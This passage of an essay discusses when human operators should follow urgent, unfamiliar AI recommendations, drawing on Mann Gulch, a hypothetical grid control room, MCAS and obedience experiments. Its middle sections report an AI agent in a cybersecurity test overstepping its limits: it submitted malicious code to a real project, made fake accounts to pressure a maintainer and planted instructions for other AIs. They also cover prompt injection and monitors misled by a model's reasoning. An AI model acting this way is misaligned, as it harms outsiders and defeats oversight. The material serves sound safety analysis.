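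Jäger uses the story to show that an authority may not have considered the layperson's reasons, which may be good. But Bocheński also had some evidence that he doesn't mention, since his instructor was willing to fly, just as Dodge was willing to lie down in the ashes. People who stake their lives on their own advice probably believe it, though they may be mistaken. An AI system has no life to stake, so operators have to judge its reliability in other ways.

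Whether an AI system can be an authority is disputed. *Experts or Authorities* (2024) argues that high predictive accuracy doesn't give AI systems genuine expertise. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) replies that an AI system can be a source of authority without being an expert. The operator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because applying the threshold requires only an estimate of how likely the proposal is to be right.

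Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, offers the most practical alternative to preemption. AI advice should join the user's own reasons instead of replacing them, and Lange lists four circumstances in which the user should withhold or reconsider deference:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI system
- there are signs of bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI source disagrees
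- the user has evidence that the AI system plausibly did not consider

Otherwise the user should defer. A shift could check this list in seconds, and the last item might have saved the city. But few people will have validated an AI system for a rare emergency, so the first item would nearly always give operators grounds to withhold deference when they most needed help. Someone forming a belief can wait for better evidence, but operators who withhold deference in an emergency end up with the familiar option, which killed most of those who chose it at Mann Gulch.

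### When is a check worth the time?

Checking is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer applied this to medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). When an imperfect test is available, the single threshold for treatment is replaced by two, and testing makes sense only if the probability of disease falls between them. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment. If the probability is above the upper threshold, even a negative result wouldn't rule treatment out, so the doctor should treat without testing.

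*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how to calculate both limits from the accuracy of the test. The calculation is easiest with odds, and a threshold of 85 percent is odds of 5.67 to 1. Suppose the control room has a live meter on the northern route that shows current in 98 percent of the cases where the AI system's recommendation is right and, perhaps because of a faulty sensor, in 5 percent of the cases where it is wrong. A reading of current multiplies the odds that the recommendation is right by 98 ÷ 5, or 19.6. A reading of no current multiplies them by 2 ÷ 95, or about 0.02.

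At the lower limit, a good reading would raise the odds to exactly 5.67, so the starting odds are 5.67 ÷ 19.6, a probability of about 22 percent. At the upper limit, a bad reading would lower the odds to 5.67, so the starting odds are 5.67 ÷ 0.02, a probability of more than 99 percent. A shift crew with almost any doubt should therefore check the meter.

If the recommendation has a 66 percent chance of being right, the shift's best option without a check is to cut off the 90,000 homes. If the shift checks the meter first and opens the line only when the meter shows current, the expected loss falls to about 40,000 homes. Most of this reduction comes from cases where the shift would otherwise have refused a sound recommendation.

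However, checking takes time, and the relay might act first and black out the city. Given the same figures, checking is still worthwhile if the chance of that is below about 9 percent. With 60 seconds left, glancing at a meter would easily keep the risk below that level, but making a telephone call probably wouldn't.

A rough check is useless when one choice looks much better than the other, because the result is unlikely to change the decision. If a man on the slope was 60 percent sure that Dodge's plan would save him, and knew that running gave him a 13 percent chance of survival, only very discouraging evidence should have changed his mind, and he had no time to look for any.

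### How delay moves the threshold

*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes several ways delay can do harm. With urgency, every moment of delay makes the outcome worse. With a deadline, waiting does little or no harm until a certain moment and a great deal after it. People often face a deadline without knowing when it is. The relay gave the control room a deadline of about sixty seconds, so the shift could use most of that time with little harm. The crew at Mann Gulch faced urgency, because each second of hesitation reduced their lead on the fire.

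Delay can also change how sure an operator needs to be. In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013, originally from 1991), Horvitz and Rutledge built a program called Protos that decides how long to calculate before recommending a medical treatment. They measured the harm from waiting in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of immediate death. Protos stops calculating when further delay would harm the patient more than a better recommendation would help.

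In one simulated case, a patient had either a life-threatening breathing problem, which required dangerous treatment, or a minor one that would probably clear up. The benefit of treating the serious problem fell quickly with delay, but the treatment stayed just as dangerous, so the threshold for giving it rose. Protos stopped calculating after 20 seconds and recommended against the dangerous treatment. When the researchers made delay less harmful, it calculated for 40 seconds and gave the same recommendation. A complete calculation also agreed, though Horvitz and Rutledge note that the early and complete answers don't always match.

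The threshold can also fall if the familiar option gets worse faster than the proposal does. Suppose that entering the ashes at once would save everyone if Dodge was right, while running offers a 30 percent chance of survival. The threshold is then 30 percent. Ten seconds later, entering the ashes would save only 60 percent even if Dodge was right, because the flames would reach some men while they were still crossing. If running still offers 30 percent, the threshold rises to 30 ÷ 60, or 50 percent. But if the chance of outrunning the fire has dropped to 10 percent, the threshold falls to about 17 percent. In that case, waiting has strengthened the case for following even though it has lowered the men's chances under both options.

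### Steps that operators can take back

Operators need less confidence to follow a reversible action because W is smaller. Suppose the shift could restore most of the city within minutes if opening the healthy line was a mistake, reducing the loss from the equivalent of 600,000 homes to 120,000. The threshold would fall from 85 percent to 25 percent, so the shift could follow a recommendation even if it was more likely to be wrong than right.

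However, the reversal has to take effect before the harm does. The shift can close the breakers again in seconds, but this won't bring the power back if the remaining lines have already disconnected. An operator should therefore ask whether the damage can be undone as well as the switching.

Operators can sometimes gain time by carrying out part of the familiar option. The less overloaded a line is, the longer many relays take to disconnect it. Suppose cutting off 30,000 homes would give the shift five minutes instead of one, enough to telephone the maintenance crew and get a reliable answer. If the northern route was intact, the shift would open the healthy line and restore the 30,000 homes. If it wasn't, they would cut off the other 60,000. With a 66 percent chance that the recommendation was right, the expected loss is about 50,000 homes, well below the 90,000 from the full drill, even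 if an outage of a few minutes counts as much as one of several hours. The shift also doesn't have to trust the AI system.

The men at Mann Gulch had no such half measure. Anyone who entered the escape fire was committed, because the main fire would soon surround him. Running past it was equally final, because a man who changed his mind 50 yards further on would have had to turn back towards the flames. Refusing ruled out the better option within seconds, even though refusing often feels like keeping one's options open.

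### Can anyone calculate this in seconds?

An operator can often decide without estimating four quantities and putting them into a formula, which nobody running from a fire can do. If the threshold is 13 percent, an operator who thinks the proposer is "probably right" should follow, and so should one who thinks the odds are even. Only an operator whose estimate is close to the threshold needs precise figures, and for that operator the two choices are nearly equally good anyway.

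An operator can also decide without knowing q precisely. Horvitz and Rutledge point out that someone who must act immediately should use the average of the probabilities they consider plausible. An operator who finds it equally believable that an AI system is 40 or 90 percent reliable in these conditions should act as if it were 65 percent reliable. A more precise estimate would be useful only if there were time to get it.

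Doctors already apply thresholds without doing arithmetic. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very likely, because the disease can kill quickly. Before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, they want to be almost certain. Doctors set these thresholds by intuition, but the thresholds shift in the direction the formula requires.

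*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* also describes how intuition can go wrong, using a mathematical model that combines deliberate calculation with fast, intuitive thinking. In this model, purely intuitive decision makers see each choice as a yes or no and ignore how accurate a test is. If they feel the harms of treatment much more strongly than its benefits, they want more certainty before treating than a full calculation would justify. This prediction is theoretical, but if it holds for operators, they would set too high a threshold for following a frightening proposal, such as walking into flames.

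A computer can do the arithmetic if experts have supplied the probabilities and losses in advance. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) describes Vista-II, a system that went into service at NASA's Mission Control Center in 1993 to help flight engineers monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. If an engine developed a fault during a critical burn, continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping too soon could force it to ditch in the ocean. Vista-II listed the possible faults by likelihood, including faults in the sensors themselves, and ranked the available actions by expected results.

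Horvitz and Barry also wanted to limit what engineers saw. More information should lead to better decisions if reading it takes no time, but in an emergency the delay and confusion can do more harm than the information does good. They therefore proposed valuing each item by its expected benefit minus the harm caused by reading it.

Vista-II worked with known engines and a list of actions its designers had drawn up. Nobody can supply W in advance for an action nobody has imagined. If the AI system that proposes the action also estimates the action's potential harm, the estimate may contain the same mistake as the proposal.

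Operators can estimate the loss from a familiar option much more reliably than the loss from an unfamiliar one, because they have practised the familiar option and know when it fails. They may still misjudge it badly under stress. Maclean writes that the men's thinking on the slope had become a matter of "fixations", and that they were repeating something they had learned in training. Rumsey could have seen that he should consider Dodge's fire without any arithmetic, just by noticing that he had no idea how far away the ridge was.

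## What if the AI system is mistaken, compromised or pursuing another aim?

Wagner Dodge stood on the same slope as his men, so they had good reason to believe that he wanted his plan to work. Operators can't assume the same of an AI system. It may be working from false data, an attacker may have tampered with it, or its training may have given it aims that its developers did not intend. Any of these could produce the same strange recommendation, but operators need different evidence to detect each one.

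### A sound system with a false reading

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX show how much harm a system can do when it acts on one false reading. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft carried two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the pilots raised it again more than twenty times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew did not know what was pushing the nose down.

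A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. They cut the power to the motor that MCAS was using, a step from an existing checklist, and landed safely without finding out what had caused the trouble. After the crash, Boeing and the US regulator directed airlines to that checklist. When a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, the crew also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They apparently switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

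MCAS was a fixed program, not AI, and it acted without asking the pilots. But an AI system given false data could be just as hard to recognise as faulty, because the system itself would not be broken. MCAS did what its designers intended for an aircraft whose nose really was too high. The second sensor was reading correctly throughout. Boeing had meant every aircraft to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays inactive if they differ too much.

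An AI system could protect operators in a similar way by showing which inputs its advice depends on. In the invented control room, software could rerun the recommendation with each important input changed, then show the shift that opening the healthy line is safe only if the northern route is in service. If the system merely has wrong information, it should also be easy to correct. When an operator enters that the route is closed, the recommendation should change.

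### When someone has tampered with it

Unlike a sensor that fails at random, an attacker can choose when to strike and what to damage. Someone who altered the maintenance database before a storm could make an AI system that is working correctly recommend blacking out the city. Comparing two sensors protects against a fault in one of them, but it doesn't help if an attacker can alter both through the same network.

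A language model receives its instructions and its data in the same form, so an attacker can hide an instruction in an email or a maintenance note and the model may follow it. This technique is called prompt injection. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which an AI agent itself tried to plant instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find them and carry them out.

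Even a modest chance of tampering can change an operator's decision. The control room's display showed 94 percent confidence, against a threshold of 85 percent. Suppose the shift thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an attacker is behind the recommendation, in which case it would certainly be wrong. The chance that it is right is then 90 percent of 94 percent, or 84.6 percent, which is below the threshold, so the shift should refuse. A long record of good advice would not reduce this risk much, because a patient attacker would leave the system alone until following it would do the most damage.

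### When training has given it other aims

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding high scores, which may not quite match what the developers want. For example, if a storm simulator did not count damage to equipment, a grid system trained in it might learn to keep homes supplied by overloading equipment, and would still have an excellent record in the simulator.

In a well-documented AISI test in July, an AI system pursued its task in ways nobody had approved. AISI asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a practice network, gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, the model submitted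 malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The instructions for that run mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which made it very hard to succeed within the rules. However, AISI says the agent behaved this way even in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

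Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI in a simulator. An agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. Just before the attack, the researchers edited this summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

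Mythos 5 often justified the attack by saying that the maintainer was simulated. It commonly cited a file in the project meant for AI coding tools, although plenty of human developers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to carry on. The researchers suspect that training had favoured reasoning that lets a task continue, but their evidence is indirect. A model's stated reasons may not show what drove its advice.

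Correcting an AI system's information in an emergency may not change its recommendation. If the control room's system behaved like Mythos 5, an operator who told it that the northern route was closed might get a new explanation for the same recommendation. If asked directly, the system might even agree that opening the line would black out the city.

Correcting a system before it starts carrying out a plan may work better. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's own replays, in which Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time. When Anthropic rewrote the reasoning before the attack to mention possible harm to real people, the figure fell to 13 percent. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped in only 5 percent of replays, even when the edited record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum"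 was at work, which would help explain why AISI's edits, made just before the malicious code went in, had so little effect.

Some newer models do much better. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. But these later models also showed more awareness that they might be in an alignment test, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver the code in 32 percent of runs, but it usually stated that its tool results were fabricated, so that figure is hard to interpret.

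All these results come from hacking challenges, so they don't show how often an AI system would give harmful advice in an emergency. However, Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that its models showed signs of treating their work as a simulation in 0.76 percent of internal use, although the work was real. An AI system trained on thousands of simulated storms to help run a power grid might likewise mistake a real storm for an exercise and recommend risks acceptable only in a simulation.

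### Why a real emergency looks like a fraud

Mythos 5 behaved much like a human fraudster, posing as a person in emails to the maintainers and using one of its fake accounts to vouch for the code. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that it told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." The maintainer had no deadline for deciding and lost nothing by refusing. An outside developer had time to run other code from the agent in a sandbox and warn the maintainers about it.

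Fraudsters use urgency and authority to stop their victims from checking, because checking would expose the lie. A telephone swindler may claim to be from the victim's bank, insist that the money will be gone within minutes, and tell the victim not to hang up. Dodge's order also came from someone in authority, required immediate action and left no time to check. A man who refused every order of that kind to protect himself from fraud would also have refused the one that could have saved him from the fire.

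Urgency is strong evidence of fraud only when honest messages are rarely urgent. Suppose that one in 1,000 messages reaching a control room is fraudulent, and that 90 percent of the fraudulent messages and 2 percent of the honest ones demand action within a minute. Out of 100,000 messages, 90 fraudulent and 1,998 honest ones would be urgent, so about 4 percent of urgent messages would be fraudulent, over forty times the rate among all messages. During a storm, nearly all the honest messages would be urgent too, so urgency would be almost no evidence of fraud.

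Operators should therefore check whether they can see the emergency for themselves. Dodge's men could see the flames, and the shift could read the overload on its own meters. If the operators have only the AI system's word for the emergency, and it also proposes the remedy, they have much more reason to be suspicious. Seeing the emergency doesn't prove that the remedy is sound, though, and an attacker might wait for a real storm before proposing a harmful action.

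Psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested obedience to an unknown authority in a 1966 experiment. A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital and told each to give a patient an unfamiliar drug, invented by the researchers, at twice the maximum daily dose on its label. Hospital rules barred nurses from taking such orders by telephone, but 21 of the 22 went to give the drug before an observer stopped them. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, only one of the nurses asked who Dr Smith was. About half of those who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high, and the rest assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe.

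The researchers also described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. Asking operators beforehand is therefore a poor way to learn how they would respond to a dubious order.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got a very different result in 1977. They used an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let the nurses consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses prepared the dose as ordered. Spiegeloog, a student psychology magazine in Amsterdam, reports that the other 16 all tried to check whether the order was correct.

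The difference between 21 of 22 and 2 of 18 is much too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. The researchers changed both the drug and the chance to consult, and nurses may have become readier to question doctors in the eleven years between the studies. Simply Psychology suggests that knowing the drug made it easier to refuse, whereas JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, emphasises the chance to consult. An operator with a minute to act on an unfamiliar proposal would have neither advantage, and so would be closer to the position of Hofling's nurses.

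Knowledge may not be enough in a crisis. PSNet's *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (2013) summarises a simulation in which a supervisor ordered trainee anaesthetists to give blood to a patient who had refused it on religious grounds. Most obeyed, and most did not question the order even when the team had a less hierarchical structure.

Hofling's nurses did have one quick check, the maximum dose on the label. Reading it would have exposed the error whether Dr Smith was an impostor or a real doctor who had misremembered the dose, while confirming his identity would have caught only an impostor. Similarly, an operator who checks what an action will do is protected against mistakes, tampering and unintended aims without having to work out which of them is behind the proposal.

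### Should some proposals need stronger evidence?

When there is no time to check a proposal's effects, operators can still see what action it involves. They might demand stronger evidence before giving the AI system more access, switching off a safeguard or doing something they can't undo. Suppose the AI system recommends blocking a relay that is about to disconnect a power line because of an apparent overload. This would be right if the relay were misreading the current, but otherwise the line could overheat, sag into trees and start a fire.

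Requests for more access or to turn off a safeguard may warrant a higher bar because an attacker, or a system with unintended aims, has more use for them than a trustworthy system does. Suppose that one emergency proposal in 200 comes from such an attacker or system, and that half of these untrustworthy proposals make such a request, compared with 1 percent of the rest. Out of 20,000 proposals, 50 untrustworthy and 199 trustworthy ones would make such a request, so about one in five of these requests would be untrustworthy. Among all other proposals, about one in 400 would be untrustworthy.

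The possible harm is also greater. A system that gains control of the breakers during a storm may still have it the next day, and a disabled safeguard can't limit the damage from the system's next error. If a wrong proposal could do ten times as much harm as the citywide blackout, the threshold formula would require 98.5 percent confidence instead of 85 percent. The operators can often get the benefit without granting the request. If the system asks for direct control of the breakers to save time, the operators can open them themselves.

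A request for access or a disabled safeguard makes it less likely that the proposal is right, so operators should adjust for that as well as for the extra harm. Where the only concern is that an action can't be undone, a separate bar would count the extra harm twice, because the formula already includes it.

The irreversibility of a proposed action is a poor warning sign when refusing is just as irreversible, as it was at Mann Gulch. Operators should require stronger justification only if following the proposal would rule out more later options than refusing it would.

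Setting a higher bar for proposals that give the AI system new access or turn off protective relays may make operators too trusting of other proposals. Opening a healthy power line does neither of these things, yet it could black out a city. An attacker who knew about the bar would choose harmful proposals that fall below it.

The hardest problem for a higher bar on switching off safeguards is that sometimes the safeguard itself fails. MCAS was designed to stop the nose from rising too far, and the crew on the night before the Lion Air crash saved their aircraft by disabling it. If an AI system had recommended the same step the next morning, pilots following a rule against switching off safeguards would have refused advice that could have saved them.

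But that crew had evidence from the aircraft itself. They could feel the nose going down as they tried to hold it up, and the two pilots' instruments disagreed. Pilots in that position could meet a demanding standard of evidence within seconds. The control room shift could also meet it quickly by comparing the current at the two ends of the overloaded line, which should be nearly equal. If the far end shows a normal load, the relay's measurement is probably wrong. A demanding standard can therefore still allow operators to switch off a safeguard, as long as they have evidence of its failure that doesn't come from the AI system.

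Sometimes operators will refuse a sound proposal because they lack evidence that it is sound, and people will be harmed as a result. Whether that is acceptable depends on who else would be at risk if the proposal were wrong. At Mann Gulch, the firefighters were likely to die if they refused the plan, and a mistaken plan would have killed only those who followed it, so they had little reason to demand extra proof. A control room that gives an AI system lasting control of the power grid also takes a risk for people whom the emergency does not threaten.

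### Would a second AI system catch the error?

A second AI system can review a proposal in seconds, but it may well make the same mistake. It may read the same outdated database or the same planted instruction. Even with different inputs, two models may reason in similar ways because they were trained on similar data or come from the same developer.

Järviniemi and colleagues found some evidence that models share habits. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, all the models they analysed gave some invalid arguments that he or she was simulated. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, all from Anthropic, often favoured the same arguments, although Mythos 5 used them more. But models differed widely in how often they attacked, which suggests that a well-chosen second model could still catch many errors.

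The table shows how much shared errors matter. Each model chooses between two actions and is right 90 percent of the time. In the right-hand column, the second model repeats 60 percent of the first one's mistakes.

| Per 1,000 proposals | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| They disagree | 180 | 80 |
| Chance of being right when they agree | 98.8% | 93.5% |

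When the shift counted the hours without power as well as the number of homes, it needed 94.4 percent confidence to open the healthy line. Agreement between two models would provide that confidence if their errors were unrelated, but not if they were shared. Disagreement lowers the chance that the first model is right to 50 percent in both cases, but if errors are shared, the second model disagrees with only 40 of the first one's 100 mistakes.

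The first model can also mislead the second. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in another incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. In AISI's July test, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A second model should therefore work from the original readings, without seeing the first model's explanation or being able to exchange messages with it.

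The second model may also have unintended aims. Anthropic describes simulated cases in which AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. For the control room, a live meter on the northern route would be a better check than another model, because it has no aims and doesn't share the first model's reasoning. The shift would still have to make sure that an attacker could not alter the meter through the same network.

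## What can be settled before the emergency?

Preparation lets operators make part of the decision while they still have time to check things. A week before the emergency, they can install a meter on the northern route, agree on who decides, and learn why anyone would disconnect a healthy line, none of which they can do with sixty seconds left.

### Actions approved in advance

Engineers can study actions beforehand and list those that operators may take without further proof. When the AI system proposes a listed action, the shift only has to check whether the conditions for using it hold, not whether the idea is sound. In the invented control room, the entry might read "Open the healthy line only while the northern meter shows current." Without that condition, the shift could have followed the list and blacked out the city.

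Lim's disaster-warning system uses controls of this kind. It checks recommendations against lists of what it may and may not recommend, limits how many people a message can reach, and gives staff a set period to reverse an action. A city official must review any recommendation that breaks a rule or for which the system's confidence is too low. Lim's results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the lists contribute.

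There are too many possible emergencies to list them all. Suppose a grid has 200 lines, and engineers simulate opening each one while one other line is already down. That makes 39,800 cases, which would take about 20 hours at the rate Kroposki gives for automated outage studies. With two lines already down, as on the winter night, there are about 3.9 million cases, which would take 82 days. More computers would shorten this, but engineers would also have to repeat the simulations at different levels of power demand. They also can't approve an action that nobody thought to simulate.

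### Default rules for everything else

For proposals that aren't on the list, operators can agree on defaults that depend on how much time they have and whether they could undo the harm.

| | Operators could undo the harm in time | They could not |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a check | Check, then act and watch for signs of failure | Act only if the check supports the proposal |
| No time for a check | Follow a system with a good record in similar conditions, and be ready to reverse | Take the familiar option, unless it is clearly failing |

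A default is most useful when a crew freezes or starts to argue, because it settles what they do next. The exception for cases where the familiar option is failing exists because of fires like Mann Gulch.

The weakness of these rules is that operators have only seconds to classify an action they have never seen. They can easily assume that because a switch can be reversed, the harm it causes can be too. An operator who can't name the step that would undo the harm should assume the harm is permanent.

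### Practising with strange advice

People under stress fall back on what they have practised most. In a talk published by the U.S. Forest Service, Weick gives two examples from South Canyon. Don Mackey, in charge of the smokejumpers, offered to sharpen a saw and help cut the line instead of supervising. Quentin Rhoades had run about 300 yards uphill before he realised he still had a saw over his shoulder, and then looked for somewhere to put it where it wouldn't burn. Weick says firefighters practise moving with their tools but never learn what it feels like to run and throw them away.

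Telling operators that strange advice is sometimes right is therefore probably not enough, and they should practise following some. Training should include both sound and unsound strange proposals, so that crews don't learn to refuse everything that looks odd or to obey every proposal.

Trainers can avoid both problems by using each strange proposal in two exercises. In one, the northern meter shows current and opening the healthy line works. In the other, the meter reads zero, everything else looks the same, and opening the line blacks out the city. A crew that always accepts or always refuses will get half of these exercises wrong. A crew that guesses has a 1 in 256 chance of getting eight in a row right. Some exercises should also include wrong advice that looks ordinary, or crews will check only what surprises them.

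Half the unfamiliar proposals in such training are wrong, but the real system may be wrong much more or less often. Trainers should tell crews the system's actual record so that they don't expect the same error rate in the control room.

*Naturalistic Decision Making Tools* (Klein, 2020) lists several methods that could supplement these exercises. ShadowBox shows trainees how experts made sense of a situation without the experts being present. In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that a plan has failed spectacularly and works backwards to find its weaknesses. A team that imagined the healthy line had blacked out the city might well have thought of an outdated maintenance record.

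The evidence that this training would work is indirect. Crews who had trained with fire shelters used them successfully at the Butte fire, and many airline pilots have never practised the crossing descents that can look wrong to them. Neither example shows that people can learn to tell good unfamiliar advice from bad. Experience can also make people less open to surprises. Weick cites evidence that firefighters are most likely to have accidents in their first two years or after 10 to 15 years on the job, and thinks the veterans may assume they have seen everything.

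### Who decides, and what can they consult?

Some people at South Canyon did not know who the incident commander was or which radio messages carried authority. A control room can avoid this by naming one person on each shift to accept or refuse urgent proposals, and a deputy for when that person is away. Everyone else then knows whom to tell if they see something the AI system may have missed, such as a maintenance crew leaving for the northern route.

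The most senior person may not be the best choice to hold authority in an emergency. Weick describes research on aircraft carriers, where a formal hierarchy runs the ship in quiet periods, but authority passes during intense flying to the people with the relevant skills, whatever their rank. The crew has a separate structure for emergencies. The crews at South Canyon could not have switched structures like this, partly because they had no agreed signal for doing so.

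Having one person announce the decision also carries a risk. Like the crews who had publicly committed themselves at South Canyon, a shift leader who has refused a proposal aloud may overlook signs that the familiar option is failing. Someone else should be assigned to watch the overloaded line and call out if that option isn't working.

The person who decides also needs a source of information that doesn't depend on the AI system. Designers could put the northern meter's reading beside the recommendation so nobody has to search for it. Managers could list the people who know which lines are out of service, then call them at random hours and time how long they take to answer. If most calls take longer than a minute, the list will be useful only in slower emergencies.

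### A proposal in five parts

Weick also suggested five things a leader should tell a crew: what we face, what we should do, why, what we should keep an eye on, and "talk to me". He writes that almost nobody at Mann Gulch or South Canyon heard anything like this. According to the website Anecdote, Gary Klein turned the five lines into the acronym STICC, for situation, task, intent, concern and calibration. The briefing in the American firefighters' pocket guide also has five parts, but NWCG's *Briefing Intent* traces that one to military field orders.

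Leykum, Lanham and colleagues (2014), in *Improving outcomes of hospitalized patients*, adapted STICC for doctors' ward rounds. In the calibration step, they ask what the team doesn't know and what it will do if something changes. They also want concerns to be specific to the patient, not just to the disease. For an AI system's proposal, this would mean naming the particular fact that could make the action fail.

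The control room's original display showed only two breaker numbers and a confidence figure. The version below has 25 words and takes ten seconds to read aloud at 150 words a minute.

| Part | What the shift hears | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | "Line Six trips in a minute." | The shift can confirm the overload on its own meters |
| Task | "Open 14 and 15." | It identifies the breakers |
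| Intent | "North takes the load." | It explains why giving up a line could help |
| Concern | "Stop if north meter reads zero. Reclose unless it rises." | It gives a check before acting and a sign of failure afterwards |
| Calibration | "Objections?" | Someone can mention the maintenance crew |

The check before acting is the more important of the two, because reclosing the breakers may come too late to prevent a blackout. Asking for objections is also pointless unless the AI system can take them into account, which Mythos 5 often failed to do.

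There is little evidence about how well such briefings work in emergencies. Leykum and colleagues planned to observe eight hospital teams, each for a week before the change and a week after it, and did not expect enough data to test for statistical significance. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* studied briefings in which surgeons paused operations to explain the current status, objectives and possible problems, then invited questions. It compared periods before and after the hospitals introduced these briefings, so something else could have caused the improvement in its title.

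The surgeons' briefings took 30 to 90 seconds, at moments they chose, while the control room had only a minute in total. *Impact of a semi-structured briefing on the management of adverse events*, a pilot study in anaesthesia, cites research showing that explicit orders work less well in stressful, changing situations, and that teams work faster when they already share an understanding. The shift leader should explain rerouting at the start of the night, so that the ten-second version during the emergency reminds the operators of something they already understand.

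### Letting the machine act unless someone stops it

Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness during hard manoeuvres or become disoriented, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. A briefing can't help a pilot who has fainted. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe a US defence study from 2005–06 which found that the crash rate had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems.

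The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. Auto GCAS locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its path and checks whether it is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it or switch it off.

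The designers ranked avoiding a collision below doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. They had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. From these flights, they concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. A conscious pilot who had seen the danger would normally have pulled up by then.

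Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. One pilot was a student who passed out during training and regained consciousness as the aircraft was levelling itself. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, so its count is not independent, but there is little doubt that the student would have crashed without it. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

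Auto GCAS has limits. It relies on GPS and a terrain database (Air Force Research Laboratory, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*), so an error in either could make it respond wrongly. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the crashes in the historical record. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively. Among the 15 test pilots they interviewed, trust depended mainly on the lack of false alarms, but it also helped that pilots already knew the manoeuvre.

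If a machine acts unless someone vetoes it, silence counts as consent. That suits Auto GCAS because an unconscious pilot can't consent and will die if nothing happens. It works poorly for an unfamiliar proposal, because a shift that can't tell whether to accept one can't tell whether to veto it either. Since the control room's threshold for accepting such a proposal is high, a shift that hesitates should end up following the drill.

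The control room could instead automate the familiar option, using software that would cut power to the 90,000 homes with ten seconds left unless the shift had chosen otherwise. The operators could then spend 50 seconds reading the meter and questioning the proposal, with much less risk that delay would black out the city. Like Auto GCAS, the software would wait until the last moment, so operators who were able to choose could still do so. A similar system could not have helped the men at Mann Gulch, because this works only when the familiar option is tolerable.

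### What European law will require

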